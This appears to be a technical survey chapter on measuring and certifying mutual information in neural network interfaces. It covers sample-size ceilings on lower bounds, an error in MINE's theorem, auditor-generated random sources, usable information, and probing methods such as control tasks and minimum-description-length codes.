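In the Gaussian example, an auditor draws N = 1,000,000 samples. Replacing one shuffled pair in a million with a true pair cuts the divergence from 106.3 nats to at most 13.8. More than a third of the time, the auditor's samples include none of the replacements.

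In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) state a weaker version in which the auditor knows both distributions only from samples, and conclude that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information. But McAllester and Stratos call their own setting "arguably awkward" for mutual information, because someone who knows the distribution of true pairs could work out the distribution of shuffled pairs without sampling it. An auditor usually has only samples of true pairs, so another argument is needed.

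### From entropy to mutual information

For discrete variables, the mutual information I(X;Y) is never larger than the entropy H(X), so any lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. McAllester and Stratos show that a distribution-free lower bound on entropy can't be large. The same limit applies to continuous variables, because their mutual information is the supremum of the values obtained by sorting them into bins, and the limit applies to every binned version.

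The proof again replaces the distribution of X with a stand-in. The stand-in keeps the probabilities of the kN² most probable values, where k is a number chosen later, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another kN² values. It has 2kN² possible values in total, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²), however large the original entropy was.

An auditor could notice the swap only by seeing some rare value twice. Each rare value has a probability of at most 1/(kN²), before and after the swap, and N samples contain N(N − 1)/2 pairs that could match. The chance of any match is therefore at most about 1/(2k), by the same calculation as in the birthday paradox. Without a match, the auditor's table of how many values occurred once, twice and so on has the same distribution for the original and the stand-in. A bound calculated from that table must be valid for the stand-in, so it also stays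 below ln(2kN²) on the original with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k. Setting δ = 0.01 and k = 34 gives a probability of 0.96 and a ceiling of 2 ln N + 4.2, which is slightly stronger than the theorem.

This derivation has a gap, because the entropy result covers only bounds calculated from the table of counts, while the theorem covers any rule, including estimators such as MINE that use the activations themselves. A different stand-in, which McAllester and Stratos do not use, closes the gap. It picks pairs at random, with replacement, from a list of N² pairs drawn from the real distribution, so its mutual information is at most ln N², or 2 ln N. With probability above one half, N picks all land on different entries, in which case they are N independent samples from the real distribution. By the same reasoning as in step 4, any valid bound stays at or below 2 ln N with probability at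 least 1 − 2δ.

This argument also applies to an auditor who can read the network's weights. If the list contains N² possible inputs instead of pairs, and the real network processes them, its activations can't carry more than 2 ln N nats about which input was drawn, whatever the network computes. Complete knowledge of the network therefore doesn't raise the ceiling, because the auditor still doesn't know the distribution the inputs come from.

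The limit affects measuring how much information an interface carries more than detecting dependence. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) extended the entropy argument to other ways of comparing true and shuffled pairs, again for bounds calculated from counts. One is total variation, which equals the best critic's success rate on true pairs plus its success rate on shuffled pairs, minus 1. It ranges from 0 to 1, and its ceiling of 1 − 1/(2kN²) is so close to 1 that it is hardly a constraint. An auditor can therefore show that an interface depends strongly on its input. But total variation is nearly 1 both for an exact copy that carries 20 nats and for one that carries 100, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

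### The error in the theorem about MINE

Belghazi and colleagues had claimed a theorem that seems incompatible with this ceiling. It states that when the critic's scores lie between −M and M, the number of samples MINE needs for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with M. McAllester and Stratos found that the proof misuses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how quickly a sample average approaches the true average. The number of samples the inequality requires grows with the square of the variable's range.

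MINE averages the critic's scores T, which have a range of 2M, and e^T, which can be as large as e^M. Belghazi and colleagues use the same bound, which contains M², for both averages. They also omit a factor of e^M when they convert an error in the average of e^T into an error in its logarithm. With both steps corrected, the number of samples required grows exponentially with M.

When the critic's scores lie between −M and M, MINE's formula never gives more than 2M, so M can't be small if the mutual information is large. An estimate of 106.3 nats requires M to be at least 53, and e^53 is about 10^23. The mistake doesn't affect the separate proof that MINE is consistent, because consistency only requires the estimate to converge eventually.

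McAllester and Stratos also consider a critic that gives the highest possible score, F, to every true pair in the sample and 0 to every shuffled pair. MINE's formula then gives F. But the sample could easily have missed a group of shuffled pairs that together have probability 1/N. If the critic would also give those pairs a score of F, the true average of e^T is at least e^F/N, and the formula with true averages gives at most ln N. Because the sample can't rule this out, we can't certify a value above ln N even when the critic separates the sampled pairs perfectly.

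### Variance with a perfect critic

More training doesn't solve the problem. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, assume that the critic has already learned the exact ratio r = p/q of true to shuffled probabilities. The estimator still has to average r over shuffled pairs. The true average is exactly 1, and the variance of r is

E_Q[r²] − 1 = E_P[r] − 1 ≥ e^(E_P[ln r]) − 1 = e^I − 1.

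The first step works because weighting shuffled pairs by r turns their average into an average over true pairs. The inequality holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. With n shuffled pairs, the variance of the sample average, and so of NWJ's estimate, is therefore at least (e^I − 1)/n. For MINE, which takes a logarithm, Song and Ermon prove the corresponding result only in the limit of many samples.

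If an interface exactly copies an input drawn from a million equally likely codes, the mutual information is 13.8 nats. The ratio r is a million when the two codes in a pair match and zero when they don't. In about 99% of runs, a sample of 10,000 shuffled pairs contains no match, so the average of r is 0. Almost all the remaining runs contain one match, which makes the average 100. The NWJ estimate is therefore 14.8 nats in most runs and about −85 in the rest. MINE does no better, because it takes the logarithm of the average, so its estimate is infinite in about 99% of runs.

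An imperfect critic can give steadier estimates, but its bound is looser. Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, clips the density ratio to a fixed range before averaging it. This reduces the variance but introduces a bias, so the result is no longer a lower bound.

Song and Ermon's result is narrower than the theorem of McAllester and Stratos. It applies only to estimators that average an exponential over shuffled pairs, whereas the theorem's sampling ceiling applies to any method claimed to have a distribution-free guarantee.

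### Guarantees and accurate guesses

The theorem allows an estimator to return 106 nats when the true value is 106.3. McAllester and Stratos proposed their difference-of-entropies estimator to produce such close estimates, and it came close to the true value in their Gaussian test. But no estimator can have a distribution-free guarantee that its estimate is close. If an estimator were within 1 nat of the true value with probability 0.99 on every distribution, subtracting 1 nat from its estimate would give a valid lower bound, which would be subject to the ceiling.

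Foresti and colleagues go further and argue that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information for every estimator that makes no assumptions. In their example, X is a random number between 0 and 1, and Y is which of n equal slices X falls in. The mutual information is ln n, and an auditor needs at least n samples to see every slice. They conclude that an estimate made from N samples without assumptions can't exceed ln N.

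This claim is too strong if it covers all estimates, since a rule can return any number. The example is more useful for showing where a good guess comes from. Someone who looked at a few dozen samples would notice that the slices have equal widths and work out n, but only by assuming that the unseen slices are like the ones in the sample. Generative estimators make the same kind of assumption when they fit a model to some of the data and rely on it for the rest.

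Mutual information equals H(X) − H(X|Y), so a lower bound on it needs an upper bound on H(X|Y) and a lower bound on H(X). The average loss of any model that predicts X from Y, measured on fresh samples, provides the first, apart from a small sampling error. The second can't be certified, because the auditor would have to show that no predictor could find more structure in X than the best known model does. McAllester and Stratos compare this to proving that superintelligent models can't exist.

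### When the auditor chooses the source

The auditor doesn't have to estimate H(X) if the auditor generated the inputs. This is the main exception to the ceiling, and it allows certificates of any size. The bound is the Barber-Agakov bound from the discussion of generative estimators:

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) − E[−log₂ q(x|y)],

where q(x|y) is the probability that the reader gives to the true input after seeing the interface.

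Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, use a convenient source for this kind of measurement. They draw each token of a 64-token sequence independently and uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so each token has 11 bits of entropy and each sequence has exactly 704. An auditor could use the same source on an interface.

1. Generate random sequences, run them through the network and record the interface.
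2. Train a reader on some of the recordings to assign probabilities to sequences.
3. Fix the reader, generate fresh sequences and measure its average loss on them in bits.
4. Subtract that loss, and a margin for sampling error, from 704.

The margin depends on the largest possible loss, so the auditor should limit it by averaging the reader's probabilities equally with uniform ones. This adds at most 1 bit to any loss and keeps every loss at or below 705 bits. Suppose the adjusted reader then averages 105 bits on 10,000 fresh sequences. The confidence interval that McAllester and Stratos give for a bounded loss has a margin of

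705 × √(ln 200 / 20,000) ≈ 11.5 bits

at 99% confidence. The auditor can certify at least 587 bits, while the distribution-free ceiling for 10,000 samples is 34.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proofs relied on stand-in distributions with far less entropy than the real one, and an auditor who generated the sequences knows that they didn't come from a stand-in. The auditor also doesn't need to estimate the exponential average from samples, because, as Song and Ermon point out, the ratio q(x|y)/p(x) averages exactly 1 over shuffled pairs for any reader.

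Tan and colleagues applied the idea to adapters, small sets of weights that people train on top of a frozen language model and often share without the training data. To find out how much an adapter can hold about its training data, they trained one with 197,000 weights on 8,192 random sequences. The adapted model could encode those sequences in about 653,000 fewer bits than their entropy. On sequences it hadn't seen, the saving was below 0.25 bits per sequence.

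The count treats a sequence as zero when its encoding is longer than 704 bits, which slightly inflates the total. But an encoder could switch to a uniform code for those sequences and use one bit per sequence to mark the choice, so the correction is at most 8,192 bits out of 653,000. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) had earlier used random sequences to measure whole language models and found 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter.

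The inputs must be random as well as known. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) points out that no lower bound on stored information is possible for a fixed dataset, because someone could build the dataset into the model's architecture without using any trainable weights. An auditor who reused a fixed list of test sequences would have a similar problem, since a reader that had memorized the list could do well with little information from the interface.

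#### Why ordinary text is harder

Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text. Using a language model's loss in its place gives too high a value if the model predicts poorly. Kuratov and colleagues used such losses to measure the information in their input vectors, comparing the model's loss with and without the vector. For text made of random words, one vector reduced the loss of Llama-3.1-8B by about 4,500 bits. This is good evidence that the vector holds a lot of information, but it does not certify that it does.

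Figures from Tan and colleagues show how large the error can be. The small language model Pythia-70M needs an average of 1,958 bits to encode a 704-bit sequence, because it expects ordinary text. If an interface let the model reproduce the sequence perfectly, its loss would fall by 1,958 bits, although the sequence contains only 704. The error would be easy to correct in the random-word experiment. If each word is drawn uniformly from a list of 100,000, it has 16.6 bits of entropy, and subtracting the final loss from that total would give a valid bound.

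An auditor could also use realistic inputs by having a language model write the texts and recording the probability it gave to each one, which supplies the p(x) that the bound requires. The auditor could instead hide a random number in each input and certify only how much of that number gets through. Tan and colleagues similarly planted random secrets in the answers to some training examples. An adapter trained directly on the answers stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets. One trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model's own attempts, stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so had nothing to be rewarded for.

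These certificates apply only to the source the auditor chose. A test with 587 bits of random tokens can show that an interface is able to carry that much, but the interface might carry much less about the photographs or patient records it normally handles, because mutual information depends on the distribution of inputs.

### The dispute over assumptions

Researchers who trust learned estimators reasonably reply that statistics relies on assumptions, and that hardly anyone demands results that hold for every possible distribution. Chen and colleagues designed their copula method with this reasoning in mind.

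The right assumptions can let an auditor certify a much larger value from the same samples. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 samples of the Gaussian example and assumes that the data are Gaussian and that the 128 coordinate pairs are independent. The auditor then only has to measure 128 correlations, and the standard error of the total is about 0.1 nats. This allows a lower bound very close to 106.3 nats, compared with the distribution-free ceiling of 23.4 nats.

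Other assumptions help only when the mutual information is small. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives intervals that are valid whenever the number of possible values of each variable is known. For a yes-or-no concept score and a yes-or-no fact, its formula gives a margin of about 0.06 bits from a million samples at 95% confidence, which would be good enough for many audits of a single concept. But with 1,000 possible values for each variable, the formula requires about 14 billion samples for a margin of a third of a bit, and the mutual information still can't exceed 10 bits.

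Proponents of this view reply that an auditor can't check the Gaussian assumption from the same samples. If the data instead come from a fixed list of 10^10 pairs, drawn beforehand from the Gaussian, the mutual information is only 23 nats. With a probability of about 99.5%, 10,000 draws from the list contain no repeats, in which case they are ordinary samples from the Gaussian. They will pass a test for normality as often as real Gaussian data would, and the auditor will certify about 106 nats, which is 83 too high.

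Nobody expects real activations to come from a list of this kind. Practical estimators rest on more plausible assumptions, but these can matter just as much. Foresti and colleagues derive an error bound for a version of MINDE, the estimator that compares two denoisers. If there is a fixed limit on how steeply the score changes from point to point, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the dimension of X and more slowly than the mutual information. However, Foresti and colleagues point out that this limit itself depends on the mutual information in each coordinate, so the bound may not avoid the exponential growth in samples.

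For one pair of correlated Gaussian variables without added noise, the steepness is 1/(1 − ρ²), which equals e^(2I). In the example with ρ = 0.9, it is about 5.3 for every pair, however many pairs there are. If a single pair carried all 106.3 nats, it would be about 10^92. Assuming a modest limit on the steepness therefore means assuming that the information is spread thinly over many coordinates. That may well be true of a particular layer, but the samples can't guarantee it.

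How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A researcher comparing two layers of the same network may be satisfied with a plausible model that predicts held-out data well. If the model is wrong in the same way as the list example, it overstates the interface's leakage, which a cautious engineer might tolerate. An auditor who has to defend a particular number against someone with reason to dispute it is in a weaker position because an opponent can accept every sample and still reject the assumption. With a source of known entropy, the auditor can answer that objection by showing how the inputs were generated.

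## The view that an audit should measure what a limited reader can extract

An auditor who generates the inputs can certify large values of mutual information by showing that a trained reader recovers those inputs from the interface. Some researchers conclude that an audit should measure the reader's performance and does not need the total mutual information. They argue that anything or anyone that receives information through an interface has limits. The next module of a network has a fixed architecture, and a clinician looking at ten concept scores has only a few minutes. Mutual information includes every bit that an unlimited reader could extract, even bits that neither the module nor the clinician could use.

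### Prediction with and without the interface

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. The auditor first chooses a family V of readers, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. A reader f takes the interface's content z and gives a probability to every possible value of the variable Y. It can also run on an empty input, written ∅, in which case it has to predict Y blind. The auditor then finds the lowest average loss that any reader in the family can achieve, with the interface and without it:

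H_V(Y|Z) = min E[−log f[z](y)]

H_V(Y) = min E[−log f[∅](y)]

Xu and colleagues call these predictive entropies. Usable information is the difference between them:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

In the biopsy example, half the patients have metastases. Suppose the best reader in the family always gives its answer a probability of 0.9 and is right for nine patients in ten. Without the interface, the best prediction has a log loss of 1 bit per patient. With the interface, the loss is 0.85 bits lower for each patient the reader gets right and 2.32 bits higher for each patient it gets wrong. The usable information is the average reduction, 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value for a single case can be negative, as it is here for the patients the reader gets wrong.

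The average can't be negative if the family satisfies a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If any reader in the family can output a given distribution, the family must also contain a reader that outputs that distribution for every input. Most networks satisfy this condition, because setting some of their weights to zero makes their output independent of the input. The condition also ensures that usable information is zero when Z and Y are independent.

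If the family contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. A reader's average loss is H(Y|Z) plus the average divergence between the true distribution of Y given z and the reader's prediction. One reader in the unlimited family predicts the true distribution, so its divergence is zero and H_V(Y|Z) equals H(Y|Z). By the same argument, H_V(Y) equals H(Y), so usable information is H(Y) − H(Y|Z), which is I(Y;Z).

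### Processing can add usable information

With a limited family of readers, the data processing inequality no longer holds. Suppose two activations a and b are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the hidden fact is whether they agree. Together they determine the fact, so the mutual information between the pair and the fact is 1 bit. A linear classifier extracts none of it, because no weighted sum of a and b gives a lower average loss than always predicting 50%. If the next layer computes the product ab, the same classifier can extract the whole bit.

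Xu and colleagues use encryption as their example. When the public key is known, a message and its encrypted version determine each other, so both have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. A family of ordinary language classifiers would extract almost nothing from the encrypted version and much more from the message, so decryption creates usable information. Usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute and impractical to reverse, so a reader with limited computing time could predict the output from the input but not vice versa.

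Measuring what a limited reader can extract deals with the secret code that mutual information can't detect, but the measure is no longer invariant under recoding. An auditor who uses linear readers may get different values for a soft model's probabilities and for the raw scores used to compute them.

Xu and colleagues also measured usable information between frames in videos of moving handwritten digits. When the digits move deterministically, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so it can't be used to put the frames in order. With an image-generating network as the family of readers, usable information generally fell as frames got further apart, and it could be used to order frames fewer than nine steps apart.

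### Estimating it from samples

A limited family also makes estimation easier. The auditor finds the lowest average losses on N samples and subtracts one from the other. Xu and colleagues proved that if every reader's log probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate is wrong by no more than

4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

The term R_N, called the Rademacher complexity, measures how flexible the family is by how closely its best-suited reader's log probabilities can follow random plus or minus signs assigned to the samples. A small family can't follow the signs closely once there are many samples, and R_N typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With B = 10 nats, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the other term is 0.54 nats. For linear readers that predict a single number with weights of limited size, the error depends on the Euclidean length of the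 activation vectors but not on their number of dimensions.

If the family contains every reader and no two samples have the same activations, then for any pattern of signs there is a reader that matches it, so R_N never shrinks. The guarantee therefore disappears when usable information becomes mutual information, as expected from the sample limit. Large neural networks can also fit random labels, so the guarantee may be too loose to help for them.

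In simulations, Xu and colleagues used the estimates to infer which of 7 to 20 variables, each with ten dimensions, were directly linked. Their readers used the wrong kind of distribution for some of the data, but still produced fewer wrong links than InfoNCE, NWJ or MINE. In one simulation, about 100 samples were enough to find every link.

The guarantee works in both directions, so it can also show that no reader in the chosen family extracts much, but it doesn't cover readers outside that family. On three datasets from fairness research, Xu and colleagues trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of networks, and other families could usually extract more of it.

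### When usable information is a lower bound

Usable information, the amount a limited reader can extract, can exceed mutual information. A reader's excess loss is the amount by which its loss exceeds the true entropy. Usable information equals mutual information plus the excess loss of the best blind reader, minus the excess loss of the best reader with access to the interface. It is therefore a lower bound on mutual information only if the blind reader's excess loss is no larger than the other reader's.

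Xu and colleagues give a case where this can fail, although they present it for another reason. Each of their readers predicts a Gaussian for Y, with a mean that is a linear function of Z and a variance fixed at ½. Usable information then equals the variance of Y times R², the share of that variance that linear regression explains. For one pair from the Gaussian example with ρ = 0.9, this is 0.81 nats, just below the mutual information of 0.83. Multiplying Y by 10 raises its variance to 100 and the usable information to 81 nats, but the mutual information is still 0.83.

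The error comes from the blind reader, which has to model a variable with variance 100 using a Gaussian with variance ½. If the readers' variance is also fitted, usable information falls to 0.83 nats, so enlarging a family of readers can reduce usable information.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) proves that this error cannot occur if the blind reader's prediction matches the overall distribution of Y at least as closely as the other reader's predictions do when averaged over everything the interface might contain. In the rescaled example, the averaged predictions have a variance of 81.5, close to the true 100. The blind reader's prediction is a worse match, so the condition fails.

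Concept audits can usually avoid the problem. If Y is a label with a fixed list of values, an ordinary classifier can predict any set of frequencies for those values without seeing its input. Blind prediction then has no excess loss, so usable information is a valid lower bound on mutual information.

### A certificate for 200 species

A single probe is enough to certify a lower bound on mutual information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies the bound that works for random token sequences to a named variable Y. H(Y) minus a probe's true average loss is never more than the mutual information between Y and the representation.

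Suppose an auditor wants to know how much a bird classifier's interface reveals about the species, and tests it on photographs in which all 200 species are equally common. The entropy of the species is ln 200, or 5.30 nats.

1. Train a probe on separate photographs to give each species a probability.
2. Mix its predictions with 1% of a uniform guess. Every species then has a probability of at least 0.00005, which keeps every loss below 10 nats and adds at most about 0.01 nats to any of them.
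3. Fix the probe and measure its average loss on 10,000 fresh photographs. Suppose it is 1.0 nat.
4. Calculate the margin for sampling error at 95% confidence, which is 10 × √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.14 nats.

The interface carries at least 5.30 − 1.00 − 0.14 = 4.16 nats about the species, or about 6 bits.

The margin doesn't depend on the probe's size, because the auditor fixed the probe before drawing the test photographs. A network with a billion weights has the same margin as a linear classifier. If the auditor instead tried 100 probes on the same test photographs and kept the best, the margin would rise to 0.20 nats.

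The result is far below the distribution-free ceiling, which is 23.4 nats for 10,000 samples. Even a perfect probe couldn't certify more than 5.30 nats, because the species label has no more entropy than that. A label would need about 15 billion equally likely values before the ceiling became the tighter limit. Each species also appears about 50 times in the test set, so the auditor avoids the problem of unseen values that makes large entropies impossible to certify.

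### Does the probe learn the task itself?

The certificate shows that the interface carries information about the species, but not that the network has identified the species. An interface that copied the photograph would get the same certificate if the probe were a good enough bird classifier. Language researchers argued about this problem from 2019 onwards, when probes were reaching high accuracy on almost every grammatical property tested.

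Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether such a probe reads grammar from the representation or simply learns the task during training. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence it appears in. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn in proportion to the frequencies of the real tags, and kept it the same in every sentence, so "river" might always be tagged as an adverb. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to memorize them.

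A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on in the sentence, the same kind of network did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

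Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not consistently help. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units worked much better on the part-of-speech task, raising selectivity to 16.6 points while lowering accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer and then guess the tag from the word.

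Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task penalizes memory, which is a normal part of knowing a language. The best possible solver needs no learned weights, because it can look up each word's tag in the training data and guess the most common tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a related difficulty with its method, which uses prompts in place of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels.

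The random tag depends only on the word, so a probe that predicts it for 92.8% of test words shows that the vector reveals which word it came from. Low selectivity therefore weakens the claim that the network has organized its vectors by part of speech, but it doesn't weaken a lower bound on mutual information. An auditor looking for a leak mainly needs the bound, because someone with a lookup table can still recover a hidden fact from the vector.

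### The length of a message

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept large probes but also measured the effort of training them. In their setup, Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the vectors make the labels easy to learn, the message can be short.

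In the online version of the code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on a probe, its starting weights and its training method.

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model. With K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits.
2. Both train the probe on the labels sent so far. They get identical probes, so Alice never has to send any weights.
3. Alice uses the probe to send the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
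4. They retrain on everything sent so far and move on to the next block. The blocks end at 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and so on, up to 100% of the labels.

The codelength is the total number of bits. Suppose two interfaces both let a bird probe reach a loss of 1.0 nat, but the first requires 500 labelled photographs and the second 5,000. For simplicity, assume that each label before that point takes the full 5.3 nats to send. Sending 10,000 labels then takes about 12,100 nats with the first interface and 31,500 with the second, although the finished probes are equally good.

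Mutual information also limits the saving, because no code can average fewer than H(Y|Z) bits per label. A codelength therefore gives a lower bound on mutual information, but a looser one than the finished probe gives, because it includes the early labels, which take more bits to encode.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Codelengths are in kilobits.

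| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the codelength, the number of bits needed to send the tags, was nearly twice as long for the random tags. Of ten probe designs tested at that layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave the real tags a shorter codelength. Codelength was also more stable, since changing the random seed changed which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy but not which had the shorter codelength.

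A second version of the code counts the probe's weights directly in the codelength, according to how far they depart from a distribution that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. Training removes units that add more to the codelength than they save. At layer 1, this left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The codelengths were similar to those of the online version. Researchers still use both methods, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them in its account of probing.

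The two remedies rank ELMo's layers differently. The real part-of-speech tags have the shortest codelength at the first layer, but selectivity is highest at the second. Selectivity rises when words are harder to identify from a layer, even if their parts of speech are no easier to predict. For an auditor who wants to know how easily someone could learn to read a hidden fact, the codelength for that fact is the more direct measure.

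### A layer holds no more than its input

Pimentel and colleagues went further and questioned what probing could reveal at all. Let S be a sentence, T the grammatical labels of its words, and BERT(S) the vectors that the language model BERT computes from the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues assume that different sentences always give different vectors, as Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for standard language models. The vectors are then an invertible recoding of the sentence, so by the data processing inequality I(T;BERT(S)) = I(T;S). This means BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence does, whatever BERT has learned. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language and not of the model. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who prefer simple probes want to know how easy the information is to extract. They call for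 a formal definition of ease and mention Xu and colleagues' work as a possible one.

They also reject the distinction between a representation that encodes grammar and a probe that learns the task. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, regardless of the probe's size.

Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. For each measurement, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. In English, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, which fell to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish, its probe extracted 0.13 bits less than fastText's.

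In theory, BERT can't hold less information than fastText, because a BERT vector reveals the word, and anyone who knows the word can look up its fastText vector. Yet even the best of 50 probes missed some of this information, apparently because the Turkish training set, at about 38,000 words, was too small for the probes to learn to extract it. On a second task, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better than fastText in every language, but its largest advantage was only 0.55 bits, in English.

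The equality depends on being able to recover the input, so it doesn't apply to every interface. A hard concept bottleneck with 112 binary scores can't hold a whole photograph, so different photographs must share the same scores, and the interface may carry much less information about a hidden fact than the photograph does. For such an interface, a probe's lower bound reflects both how much information the bottleneck lets through and how easily the probe can read it.

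### How many labels the reader gets

Usable information describes the best reader in a family, but an actual reader has to be trained on a limited number of labels. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore made the amount of data part of the measure. They train two predictors on the same N labels, one with the representation and one without it, and compare their expected losses on new cases. As N grows, the difference approaches usable information for that family, or mutual information if the family contains the true distribution. They criticize codelength because it instead grows without limit as the dataset grows.

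Unlike usable information, their measure can be negative on average. They trained probes on 50 dataset sizes, from a single label to the full collection, in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. With few labels, the vectors from BERT and similar models worsened predictions of English grammatical relations because the probes overfitted, while fastText helped even then. In the part-of-speech task, probes on random word vectors needed many more labels than probes on fastText to approach the same performance. This fits the theory, since both kinds of vector identify the word.

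For an audit, the whole curve of probe performance against training data may be more useful than its endpoint. The next module usually trains on the full dataset, so the auditor should give the probe at least as much data. A person who sees a few dozen cases is closer to the start of the curve, where information that the interface contains may be useless to them or mislead them.

### Checking probes on newer models

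Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, includes selectivity among its checks on probes. Researchers now adapt the controls to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from earlier in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognizing a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, was higher than the control's by an average of 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B.

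Another check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning as State Transition* to test whether Qwen2.5-7B represents the answers to reasoning problems before it writes anything. On the easiest true-or-false logic puzzles, the probe scored 80.7% with the trained model and 51.2% with the random one, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the accuracy comes from the model rather than the probe.

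Their own results don't support this for every task. On the easiest multiple-choice version of a second logic test, the probe scored 57.2% with the random network, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% with the trained model. Part of the perfect score therefore reflects what the probe can learn from the question without the model's training.

### Bound features and stitched networks

A network may represent that a scene contains something red, something blue, a square and a circle without representing which shape has which colour. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, used probes to measure how much information image models retain about these combinations. They list every possible object, such as a red square, and record which ones are in the scene. They control how the synthetic scenes are generated, so they can calculate the entropy of this list. A chain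 of probes then predicts whether each object is present, and each probe also receives the correct answers for the objects before it. Subtracting the sum of the probes' losses from the entropy gives a lower bound on the information retained, as in the certificate for 200 species.

Vision transformers compute one vector for each patch of an image and another that summarizes the whole image. In one study, the patch vectors held almost all the information about which features belonged together. The summary vector held less than half, and most of what the probes found there required multiplying activations together, so a linear probe would have missed it.

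These two findings don't have equal support. A probe that extracts nearly everything from the patches proves that the information is there, apart from sampling error. But "less than half" is an upper limit, and it depends on the failure of the probes Huang and colleagues tried. They also isolate the combinations by subtracting the information about individual features from the information about objects. The result is a difference between two lower bounds, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

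Usable information also gives a way to compare two interfaces. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) applies it to stitching, in which researchers connect the first part of one network to the last part of another. They train a small adapter, the stitcher, to convert the first network's activations into a form that the last part of the second network can use. If the combined network predicts as well as the second network did, the first interface supplies everything that this last part was using for the task.

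Almudévar and Ortega proved that the usable information about the answer that the second interface adds to the first equals the increase in loss after stitching, or zero if the loss falls. The family of readers consists of the second network's final module, with or without a stitcher in front of it. The result depends on the direction of stitching. A layer's input can always replace its output, with the layer itself as the stitcher, but the output may have lost information that was in the input. A fair comparison therefore needs a stitcher in each direction, and Almudévar and Ortega use the lower of the two scores.

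They also found that several standard measures of similarity between networks estimate usable information for particular families of readers. Two interfaces can look different to a reader that can only rotate one to match the other, but identical to a more flexible reader. A claim that two interfaces carry the same information is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which readers.

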